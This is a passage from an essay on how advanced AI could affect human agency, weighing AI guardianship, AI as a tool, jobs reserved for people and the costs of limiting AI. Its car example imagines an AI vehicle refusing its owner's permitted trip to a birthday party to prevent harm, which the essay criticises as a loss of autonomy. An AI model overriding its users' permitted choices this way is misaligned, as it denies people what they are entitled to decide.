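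Krook worries more about personal control. He assumes that artificial general intelligence would act in everyone's best interests, but thinks it would still become humanity's guardian. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a judge gives one person power over another's money, property and life choices, as happened to the singer Britney Spears from 2008 to 2021. People would have to choose between deciding for themselves, with worse results, and following the machine's advice. The more decisions they left to it, the worse they would become at thinking critically and making decisions themselves.

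Krook's best example is a car. According to a study he cites, Waymo's self-driving cars had 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage than human drivers and 92% fewer for injuries. He imagines a smarter car whose purpose is to prevent harm, and which refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party on a rainy Sunday night.

Part of this problem comes from the car's design, since another model could warn her about the rain and then drive. But driving in bad weather also endangers other road users, so a government might require the car to refuse. Krook also holds that no reward can make up for a loss of autonomy. That claim is too strong for small losses, since most people accept speed limits for safety. It is more convincing if the machine also decides where she lives and whom she marries.

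People might also lose the less obvious skill of asking what they should aim for. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that even a perfectly accurate AI cannot settle which goals are worth pursuing. If AI keeps presenting people with goals that are ranked and ready to carry out, they may get out of practice at asking that question themselves. The AI that builds houses on request has this fault too, because people get whatever they think of and have no reason to think for long about what they want.

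### AI as a tool

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), economists who doubt that rich countries should keep pursuing growth, make a more detailed proposal in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They draw on the social critic Ivan Illich, who distinguished "industrial" tools, which make people dependent, from "convivial" tools, which users control and which increase their autonomy. They think AI can be convivial when people use it to solve particular problems, but not when it makes decisions on their behalf.

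The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others have proposed a "scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, already helps researchers in roughly this way. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes a similar vision, in which AI tutors and thinking aids make people more capable but people still make the decisions. Supporters of this vision believe that agency is part of what makes a life go well, so handing decisions to AI would be a loss even if it decided well.

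AI tools without aims of their own would protect people's control over decisions better than their efficacy. A doctor who signs off an AI's diagnoses makes the final decision but contributes hardly any of the skill. A scientist who wanted to make a discovery herself could choose not to ask the AI for the answer, but a colleague might ask it first. Such tools could therefore still take away the joys of discovery. To keep them, people would have to limit what the tools can do or what they ask the tools to do.

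Mathematicians are already debating how much of their work AI should do. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, would welcome machines that do more of the technical work of proof while people look for the ideas that give it direction. He uses the example of Niels Henrik Abel, who proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree or higher, and Évariste Galois, who later explained why using the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, but Galois's theory transformed algebra.

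Klainerman expects people to keep supplying ideas like Galois's. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal this year, predicted in July that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and would come up with good definitions and conjectures as well as proofs. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible, partly because it demoralises young researchers. But if Tsimerman is right, mathematicians could keep the conceptual work only by agreeing not to give it to machines. Klainerman also proposes an academic consortium that would provide AI tools and protect unpublished ideas. The consortium could give mathematicians some say over the tools, however capable they became.

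### Tasks that people keep for themselves

O'Neill and colleagues want AI to do the work people dislike, such as data entry and dangerous labour, and to leave teaching, care, the arts and research to people. AI does not seem to be developing this way, judging by their own figures. Across 417 occupations, the jobs most at risk of automation in estimates from 2013 were those that people found less satisfying and meaningful. In estimates from 2023, this pattern was weaker or even reversed, and the exposed jobs included those of teachers, therapists and senior executives. The two sets of estimates used different methods, which may explain part of the change, and a job exposed to AI will not necessarily disappear.

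One proposal is to spend some of the gains from AI on guaranteed jobs in areas such as education, mental health and restoring the environment, for fear that a basic income alone would leave people with a "meaning vacuum".

Desmond (2025), in *Against the Right to Work, for the Right to Contribute*, thinks that guaranteeing jobs could defeat this purpose. People's self-esteem depends partly on what others think of them, and others may see a guaranteed job as a handout. Desmond compares such a job to romantic love, which is worth much less to someone who knows their partner is only acting out of duty. The evidence is indirect and comes from studies of preferential hiring, in which people tended to assume that those who benefited were less competent.

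The philosopher Gregory Kavka had two answers to this worry. A guaranteed job is probably still better for someone's self-esteem than no job, and colleagues care more about how well she works than about how she was hired. The experiment in the Rohingya camps gives Kavka some support, though the workers there believed their work was useful.

Desmond would replace the right to work with a right to contribute, meaning a right to opportunities, paid or unpaid, to benefit others. He argues that people get self-esteem, skill and company from contributing, and that their money can come from somewhere else. This is a good argument today, when plenty of people need help. In the post-instrumental condition, there would be almost no such opportunities unless some tasks still required people.

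*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) suggests two roles that might remain for humans. Many believers want a human being to perform religious acts because they think only humans have souls. And only people can make the final judgement about whether AI is behaving as they want, since the answer depends on their values and experience rather than on intelligence. Someone whose job was to make that judgement would be able to make a difference and would have some influence over society's direction. If citizens took turns, as they do on juries, many people could share the job. But according to the paper, both roles are likely to shrink as AI gets better at imitating human values and people get used to its services.

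Reserving whole professions for humans could help some people at the expense of others. In *The Right to Useful Unemployment*, Illich complained that industries and professions had taken over so much that people could hardly be useful to themselves or others outside a job. A law that let only licensed humans practise medicine would protect doctors, but it would leave a retired man who wants to nurse his friends no more useful than before.

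Whether a task reserved for people still has meaning depends on why they reserved it. Suppose two towns have the same law keeping machines out of classrooms, and their teachers teach the same lessons. In the first town, parents want people to bring up their children, so a teacher gives them something no machine can, just as athletes give spectators a contest between humans. The second town only wanted to keep teachers busy, and its children would be better off with machines. A teacher there who cared about the children would have a reason to step aside.

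### Cures that come late, and rivals who accept no limits

Limits on AI could cause deaths by slowing medical progress. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues for preventing the development of general and superintelligent AI, accepts that AI is already helping to cure disease and solve scientific problems. The number of deaths would depend on how much slower progress would be without those more advanced systems. If a disease kills a million people a year and limited tools find the cure five years later than superhuman agents would have, five million people die because of the delay. Those people lose every kind of agency, and most of them would probably have accepted a good deal of dependence on machines to live.

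The delay might be short if, as Eric Drexler has suggested, superhuman abilities could come from many narrow services, none of which is an agent with broad aims. *Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-Risk* reviews his idea but considers pressures that could lead people to build agents anyway. Mitelut and colleagues propose a different solution, in which an AI looking for a cancer cure would also have to avoid reducing the agency of patients or of society. They concede that they have not worked out how to build such a system or make sure it pursues this goal faithfully.

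Competition may be a bigger obstacle to putting agency first than slow cures. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* doubts that a world in which AI cures cancer but leaves everything else alone would be stable, because somebody would push further. One company with a superhuman agent could outdo thousands that had stuck to AI tools. Individuals would add to the pressure. Yudkowsky would like people to grow more intelligent gradually, at a pace that suits them. A commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* replied that among six billion people, at least one would want to become superintelligent immediately, and could then make everyone else's efforts unnecessary.

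A limit would therefore have to bind people who never agreed to it, and whoever enforced it would have to find hidden data centres anywhere in the world. Finding them might itself take a very capable AI, like the guardians that Forethought would put in every inhabited star system. Another commenter similarly defended Banks's Minds, arguing that people need something like them for protection against would-be conquerors.

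### The two designs beside plain abundance

In plain abundance, machines supply what people need and nobody has designed them with agency in mind.

| | Plain abundance | AI that expands options | Limits on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal control | Wide, while the income is secure | Widest, unless the AI overrules people for their own good | Narrower for anyone who wants the forbidden help |
| Efficacy | Mostly in friendships, families and chosen projects | Similar, or lower if people stop needing one another | Higher in reserved tasks, sometimes at the cost of those they serve |
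| Shared say | Depends on who controls the machines | A voice in disputes with neighbours, but perhaps none in the AI's rules | Potentially the greatest, if people set the limits together |

The last entry depends on what O'Neill and colleagues call collective self-limitation, in which communities decide democratically how much is enough. If a few companies or officials chose the limits instead, people would lose some control over their own lives without having a say in those limits. Even a fair vote would have a weakness, because healthy voters would be deciding how long sick people should wait.

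A society could combine the two designs. AI could cure serious illness and provide everyone with a fixed income, while each community decided whether to keep machines out of its schools, kitchens or courts. The doctor would not get her patients back, but she might teach biology at a school whose parents wanted human teachers, and she would have a vote on whether the school kept them.
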